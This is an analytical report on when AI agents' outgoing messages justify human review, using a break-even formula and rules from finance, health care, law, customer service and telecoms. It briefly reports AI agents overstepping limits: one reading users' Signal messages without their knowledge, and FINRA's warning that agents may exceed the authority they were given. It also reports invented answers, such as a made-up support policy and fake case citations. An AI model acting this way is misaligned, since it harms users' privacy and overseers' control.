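An owner who is hard to find has much less reason to be careful. Suppose an unsupervised agent is expected to do $20,000 of damage to other people's reputations, but only one victim in ten identifies the owner and wins. The owner can expect to pay $2,000, so anyone who hopes to gain $5,000 from the agent will still run it. If half the victims could identify the owner and win, the expected payment would be $10,000, and running the agent would no longer make sense. Platforms could help by requiring a verified owner for each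 agent's account, even if they don't publish the name.

Liability can discourage useful messages, because an agent's owner pays for every bad message but doesn't collect what the good ones are worth to recipients. An airline that loses a few cases might withdraw a chatbot that gives thousands of customers correct answers at night. This is less of a worry with unsolicited email, which does most recipients little good.

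When small losses are spread over many people, a regulator can act even if no single person would sue. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that Ireland's data protection authority got the social network X to stop training AI on other people's data that Grok Bot had collected, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who has connected the agent. The person in the photos may never learn that an agent saw them, so a right to sue would have been little use to them.

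## How much risk different sectors can accept

A florist and a law firm could run the same agent with the same error rate and reasonably give it different permissions. How much error an owner can accept depends on how much harm a bad message would do and what it costs to have someone check the messages.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a message is bad, L the loss it causes, c the cost of checking one message, and r the share of bad messages that checking catches. Sending without a check costs p × L per message on average. Checking costs c every time, and the bad messages that slip through still cost p × (1 − r) × L. Unchecked sending is therefore cheaper when

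p < c / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. As an illustration, suppose a check costs $1 and catches 80% of bad messages. If a bad message costs $20, the break-even rate is 1 / (0.8 × 20), or 6.25%, so the owner saves money by sending messages unchecked as long as fewer than one in 16 is bad. If a bad message costs $5,000, the rate falls to 0.025%, or one in 4,000. An owner would need about 12,000 clean messages to show that an agent's error rate is that low.

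L, the loss from a bad message, should include what recipients lose, so it grows with the number of people who get the same text. A false claim that costs each reader $20 costs $520 if 26 people read it. One check covers all 26, so the break-even error rate, above which checking is worth its cost, falls from 6.25% to 0.24%.

The break-even rate rises when people check badly. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. With r that low, the break-even rate rises to 37% for a $20 loss and to 0.15% for a $5,000 loss. Unchecked sending looks better only because checking catches so little, and the agent is no safer than before.

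Sometimes a message isn't worth sending, with or without a check. Say a message is worth $2 to the owner, 0.2% of the agent's messages are bad, and each bad one costs $5,000. Without checking, errors cost an average of $10 per message. Checking costs $1 per message and the errors it misses cost an average of $2, for a total of $3. Both figures are more than the message is worth, so the agent shouldn't write it.

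Averages are also a poor guide when losses are rare and very large. Suppose two companies have agents that each cause an average loss of 20 cents per message. At one, a message in 100 costs $20. At the other, a message in ten million costs $2 million. A $1 check would save each company an average of 16 cents, so under the formula neither should pay for it. The first company can cover its losses out of ordinary income. The second, if it sends 1,000 messages a day, has a 3.6% chance each year of a loss that might put it out of business. Checking every message would cost it $365,000 a year and still leave a chance of about 0.7%. It would do better to keep the agent from opening any file that could cause a $2 million loss.

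### Finance: who gets the message

American brokers had to decide which messages to check long before they had AI. Their regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, sorts written messages mostly by how many people get them. The strictest check is approval by a principal, a manager qualified to supervise a broker's staff.

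| Message | Check the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal approves it before use |
| Goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days ("correspondence") | The firm supervises and reviews, and can do so afterwards |
| Goes to more than 25, but recommends no investment and promotes nothing the firm sells | Same as correspondence |
| A post in an interactive online forum | Same as correspondence |
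| Goes only to institutional investors, such as large pension plans | The firm's own written procedures, with training and follow-up if it doesn't review everything first |

When an agent answers one customer's question about her account, the reply counts as correspondence, so nobody has to approve it first. If the agent sends 26 customers a note promoting a fund, a principal must approve the note. These requirements roughly match the benefit of review, since checking one widely read text prevents much more harm than checking one private reply.

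The rule is harder to apply to an agent that sends 1,000 customers slightly different versions of the same pitch. Each version has one reader, but together they work like an advertisement. FINRA admits in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) that it can be hard to tell which standard covers an AI-written message, and that the speed and volume of such messages make this harder.

Whatever its category, a broker's message must be fair and balanced, and it can't contain false, exaggerated or promissory claims. Brokers have also had very little freedom to predict how an investment will perform. The SEC approved a looser rule on 15 October, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* (2026). From a start date that FINRA has yet to set, brokers may send projections if they have procedures to ensure they suit the likely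 finances and goals of the intended audience. An agent allowed to send projections would therefore need to know a good deal about its readers.

Brokers must also keep records. For each message to a wide audience, the file must hold a copy, the dates of use, and the name of the principal who approved it. If no principal approved the message in advance, the file must name the person who prepared or distributed it. If an agent wrote and sent the message, the firm has to decide whom to name. Plyler (2025) points out in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that record-keeping duties also cover a chatbot's output.

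### What FINRA has added for agents

So far, FINRA has given advice on agents without making new rules for them. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to track and restrict what an agent does. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. With these records, a broker could at least tell which of its agent's messages came from a model it had since replaced.

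Summarising documents was the most common use of generative AI among firms FINRA surveyed, and it carries much less risk than writing to investors. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists agents that converse with people among the types that brokers are starting to explore. He notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. For example, a new broker soon learns from colleagues that a certain client panics at the word "volatility", but an agent won't know this unless somebody writes it down.

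FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. SEC examiners similarly plan to check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties and what they have told investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026).

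But FINRA may soon relax the approval rule itself. In July it proposed letting each broker decide which messages to retail investors need a principal's approval before use. The broker would have to write down its procedures and consider, among other things:

- how complex the product is
- whether the message recommends something
- whether it targets a particular person
- how the firm will distribute it
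- whether the firm or its staff have had problems with similar messages before

Research reports aimed at retail investors would still need prior approval, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* (2026). The comment period closed on 11 September. In *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, Corso (2026) reports that a group of state regulators urged FINRA to watch brokers' use of AI and social media more closely.

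The proposal would let a broker grant an agent permission gradually. FINRA argues mainly that prior approval takes too much effort at the speed AI works, so c in the formula is too high. FINRA offers no evidence that p is low for AI-written messages.

### How much the principals miss

Brokers must file some of their retail communications with FINRA, and a principal has to approve each one before the firm files it. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms filed after using them, and found that 10% broke the rules. So qualified people whose job was to catch violations had approved roughly 17,000 communications that contained them.

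Firms filed 4,501 communications before use, and 24% of them broke the rules. New brokers, who must file in advance during their first year, submitted 1,295 of these, and 69% of theirs broke the rules. The rate for the rest was about 6%, so the overall figure doesn't show that checking in advance makes messages worse.

These figures can include communications that broke the rules by omitting a disclosure, which may harm nobody. The filings cover only certain products and firms, so they aren't a random sample of what brokers send. FINRA doesn't separate out messages that AI wrote. Nobody recorded how many bad drafts the principals rejected, so r remains unknown.

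Still, new and established brokers differ greatly, and FINRA proposes to keep the new ones under close review. It would start their year of advance filing with the first communication they file, because many now wait months to file anything and so avoid part of the year's requirement. A broker could treat a new AI agent the same way by starting its trial period with the first message to a customer rather than on the day the broker installs the software.

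FINRA also asked for comments on short factual notices that computers already send automatically, such as account balances, order updates and price alerts. An ordinary program can fill in a balance without any risk of inventing one, so a broker gains little by giving this work to a language model.

### Health care: replies that could injure someone

Doctors in the United States get many more messages from patients than they did before the pandemic, and several large health systems use AI to draft replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old.

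The most worrying result comes from a study with 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Even if severe harm is valued at only $5,000, which is very low, 7% is 280 times the break-even rate in the illustration.

How well AI answers patients' messages depends heavily on the type of question. In a study of vascular surgery, GPT-4 gave appropriate and complete answers to all 20 simple administrative questions, but to only 75% of 20 complex ones. Five urologists accepted 47% of GPT-3.5's answers to requests for medical advice, although they thought the risk of harm was minimal. A single error rate for all patient messages would hide this difference. A clinic could give an agent more freedom with questions about opening hours than with questions about chest pain, provided that the agent can tell them apart,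 even when a patient mentions chest pain at the end of a request to move an appointment.

In three trials in working clinics, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of AI-drafted replies, though the share later rose to 36% in one trial. In that trial, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that few clinicians used the drafts and that nearly all drafts needed editing. By contrast, when Alibaba's support workers used a draft, they usually sent it unchanged.

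Drafting didn't reliably save time. In one trial, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. Another found no change in time, although clinicians reported less exhaustion. So supporters of restriction can't assume that draft-only access keeps most of the benefit in medicine, because there may not have been much benefit. The same results also give little reason to let the agent send messages itself, since clinicians rewrote so much of what it produced.

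### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Heavy editing suggests that clinicians read the drafts, but they may fix the tone and miss a wrong dose. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

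If doctors caught only a third of the dangerous drafts in the cancer study, the share that reached patients would fall from 7% to about 4.7%. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different messages and different kinds of error, but it suggests that review by a doctor may be a much weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Evidence from real clinics is similar, though it concerns advice to clinicians rather than replies to patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 clinics in Kenya that used an AI adviser in 2024. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians kept about 42% of these recommendations out of their final notes, but the other 67 appeared there.

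In 118 cases, the same tool also removed a risk that was in the clinician's first notes. This supports reversing the usual roles, so that a person writes the reply and the software checks it for mistakes. If the software misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without the software, unless having it has made the clinician careless.

A smaller study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, gives a more hopeful result. One of the 50 AI drafts it audited recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used that draft removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in. One error and six doctors are far too few to estimate r, but a false claim about something physical may be easier to spot than a slightly wrong instruction.

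Better models make fewer errors, but those that remain can be worse on average. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* examined 50 dialogues per model about how to prepare for a colonoscopy. Mistral Large made 114 errors, of which 37 were harmful, while OpenAI's o3 made 17, of which 11 were harmful. Patients are clearly better off with o3, but its errors were twice as likely to be harmful, so a clinic that measured L on the older model and then updated only p would underestimate the new agent's risk.

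All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. Before letting one reply to clinical questions alone, a clinic would need to know how often it makes harmful errors when answering that clinic's own messages.

### California's disclaimer and its exemption

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer goes at the top of an email or letter and must stay visible throughout an online chat. Administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills, don't need one.

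The law doesn't require a label on a message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. An agent may send clinical messages without review if it labels them, but the exemption gives clinics a reason to have a person check each message before it goes out. That seems sensible if the review works. But if doctors miss two-thirds of the errors, patients get many faulty messages without the label that might have led them to double-check.

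Patients often can't tell whether AI wrote a reply. In one trial that Hu and colleagues describe, patient advisers failed to distinguish AI replies from human ones in 76% of cases. In another study, of 1,455 people, those who learned that AI was involved were only slightly less satisfied, and they still preferred the AI-assisted replies. Clinics could reasonably label the reviewed messages too.

The AI law AB 3030 doesn't set an error rate or require clinics to measure one. Responsibility for a harmful reply still depends on older duties, mainly the professional standard of care and medical privacy laws.

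### Law: secrets and supervision

Each US state sets its own rules of professional conduct for lawyers, usually based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how that model applies to generative AI. The opinion isn't binding, but state bars and courts pay attention to it.

For law firms, confidentiality is the greatest obstacle to letting an agent send messages. Opinion 512 advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a tool that learns from what users enter, because the tool might later reveal it to someone else. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. An agent that reads a firm's inbox takes in such information all day, so the firm has to know what the supplier does with it before considering whether to let the agent send messages.

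Supervision is the other main duty. Managers at a firm must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. The ABA also expects lawyers to check AI output, but how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. In one example from the opinion, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of contracts may not need to recheck every one after testing the tool by hand on a smaller set. Even a profession known for caution therefore accepts lighter checking in some cases, though an error in an email, unlike one in a summary, would reach people outside the firm.

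State guidance is mostly similar. In Opinion 705, of February 2025, a Texas ethics committee also stressed confidentiality and checking the output. The Florida bar's Opinion 24-1, issued a few months before the ABA's opinion, covers chatbots that talk to the public. It says firms should tell people they are dealing with an AI program, not a lawyer. It also suggests screening questions to find out whether someone already has a lawyer, since lawyers generally may not discuss a case directly with another lawyer's client. An agent that emails everyone named in a file could break that rule even if its message is accurate.

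Checking is expensive here as well. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a check takes six minutes, c is $30. With r still at 0.8, the break-even rate for a $5,000 loss is 0.75%, thirty times the rate for a $1 check. For a leak that costs $500,000, it is 0.0075%, or about one message in 13,000. A firm could sensibly let an agent arrange meetings unchecked and still have a lawyer read anything about the substance of a case.

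Even then, the lawyer has to read it properly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer had signed the brief, so it had nominally passed a human check.

This guidance applies old duties of confidentiality, competence and supervision to a new tool. None of it is based on measurements of how often AI makes mistakes in legal correspondence, and the duties would still apply even if agents were nearly perfect.

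### Customer service and sales

Companies that sell to the public accept more error because most bad replies cost little to fix, the customer usually wrote first, and there are too many messages for people to check. If a wrong reply typically costs $20, an error rate of 2% is well below the illustrative break-even rate of 6.25%.

That reasoning fails when the errors are linked. In April 2025, Cursor, a programming tool, had an AI answering its support email. Customers asked why the program kept logging them out when they changed computers, and the AI told them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Some customers said publicly that they were cancelling. The company apologised and said it would label AI replies to support email. One wrong reply would have cost it a refund, but people took the invented policy for news and passed it on.

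Other companies have pulled back from replacing staff with AI because of quality. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. The next year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, and the staff union said calls had been increasing.

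Neither company gave up AI. They seem to have misjudged how many customers needed a person. That mistake is different from trusting an agent that gives false answers, but it still belongs in L, because a customer who gets a correct but useless answer may leave without complaining.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a company may have to honour what its chatbot promises, under the ordinary law of negligence. A shop can therefore roughly estimate its maximum loss from most bad replies, such as a wrongly promised discount. It can also limit that loss, for instance by letting the agent offer refunds of up to $50 and passing anything larger to staff.

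### Calls, emails and the duty to disclose

American law is much stricter about an agent that calls strangers than about one that emails them. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, a company needs a person's consent before calling them with such a voice, and FCC rules require written consent for sales calls. People who get illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly.

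A company whose agent made 1,000 sales calls without consent would therefore risk at least $500,000 in damages, even if every call was polite and accurate, because the offence is making the call. The Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law, so the company might argue that the agency misread it, but it would face those damages if the court disagreed.

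Commercial email needs no prior consent under the federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. The sender has to be honest about who is writing, give a postal address and let people opt out. So an agent can legally email strangers in bulk even when it couldn't legally phone them. Congress wrote the two sets of rules to deal with older problems, robocalls and spam, and didn't base the difference on any finding that AI is more dangerous by phone.

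Disclosing that an agent is an AI is a separate duty. Since 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, goes further. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This clearly covers a customer service agent on WhatsApp. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that drafts a reply for an employee to send, because the recipient is dealing with the employee.

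This duty falls on the provider of the system, which may not be the shop that uses it. Article 50 also covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI wrote the text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As in AB 3030, human review removes the need for a label, and nobody has to show that the review was any good.

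Article 50 is specific to AI, but it protects people from being misled about whether they are talking to an AI. An agent that discloses that it is an AI and then gives the wrong delivery date has complied with it.

### Messages inside a team

An agent that writes only to colleagues is usually the easiest to justify. Suppose a muddled update wastes two minutes for each of six people, at 50 cents a minute, for a loss of $6. A $1 check that catches 80% of errors is then worth its cost only if more than about 21% of updates are muddled. Colleagues also know who runs the agent and can ask that person if something looks wrong, and a correction reaches everyone who saw the mistake.

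Regulators mostly leave internal messages to the employer. FINRA, for instance, excludes a broker's internal messages from its category of institutional communications, although training material for another broker's staff doesn't count as internal.

But some internal messages are as risky as external ones. A wrong dose in a note between nurses can injure a patient. If a law firm has promised to keep a lawyer away from a case because of a conflict of interest, an agent that posts about the case in a channel she reads would break that promise. The $6 estimate applies only to an agent that can't open patient records, client files or bank accounts.

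### The sectors compared

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for agents, so an owner that complies with all of them still has to decide how many bad messages are acceptable, based on its own losses and tests. The losses and permissions in the table are judgements, and a company with unusual customers could reasonably reach different ones.

| Sector | Typical loss from a bad message | Current rule | What the rule rests on | Permission it supports |
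|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, replies to one customer | A wrong figure or poor advice, from a few dollars to someone's savings | Supervision, later review and records | Older duties | Send routine facts; approval for anything like advice |
| Finance, promotions to many | The same loss, multiplied by the number of readers | A principal approves first; FINRA has proposed to relax this | Older duties; the proposal cites filing data that doesn't separate AI | Draft only |
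| Health care, clinical | Possibly severe injury | In California, a disclaimer unless a licensed provider reviews | A law about AI, with no error standard | Draft only, with planted errors to test the reviewers |
| Health care, administrative | A missed appointment or a billing mistake | Privacy law; no AB 3030 disclaimer | Older duties | Send in fixed wording; pass on anything clinical |
| Law | A leaked secret, a lost case or a fine | Confidentiality and supervision, as in Opinion 512 | Older duties applied to AI | Draft only, except for scheduling |
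| Customer service | A refund or a lost customer | In the EU, disclosure under Article 50; elsewhere mostly consumer law | A law about AI, aimed at deception | Send within limits on refunds and promises |
| Sales calls with an AI voice | At least $500 for each illegal call | Prior consent in the United States | A 1991 law on artificial voices | Call only people who have consented |
| Inside a team | A few minutes of colleagues' time | Mostly the employer's own policy | Older duties of confidentiality | Send to an allowlist, without access to sensitive files |
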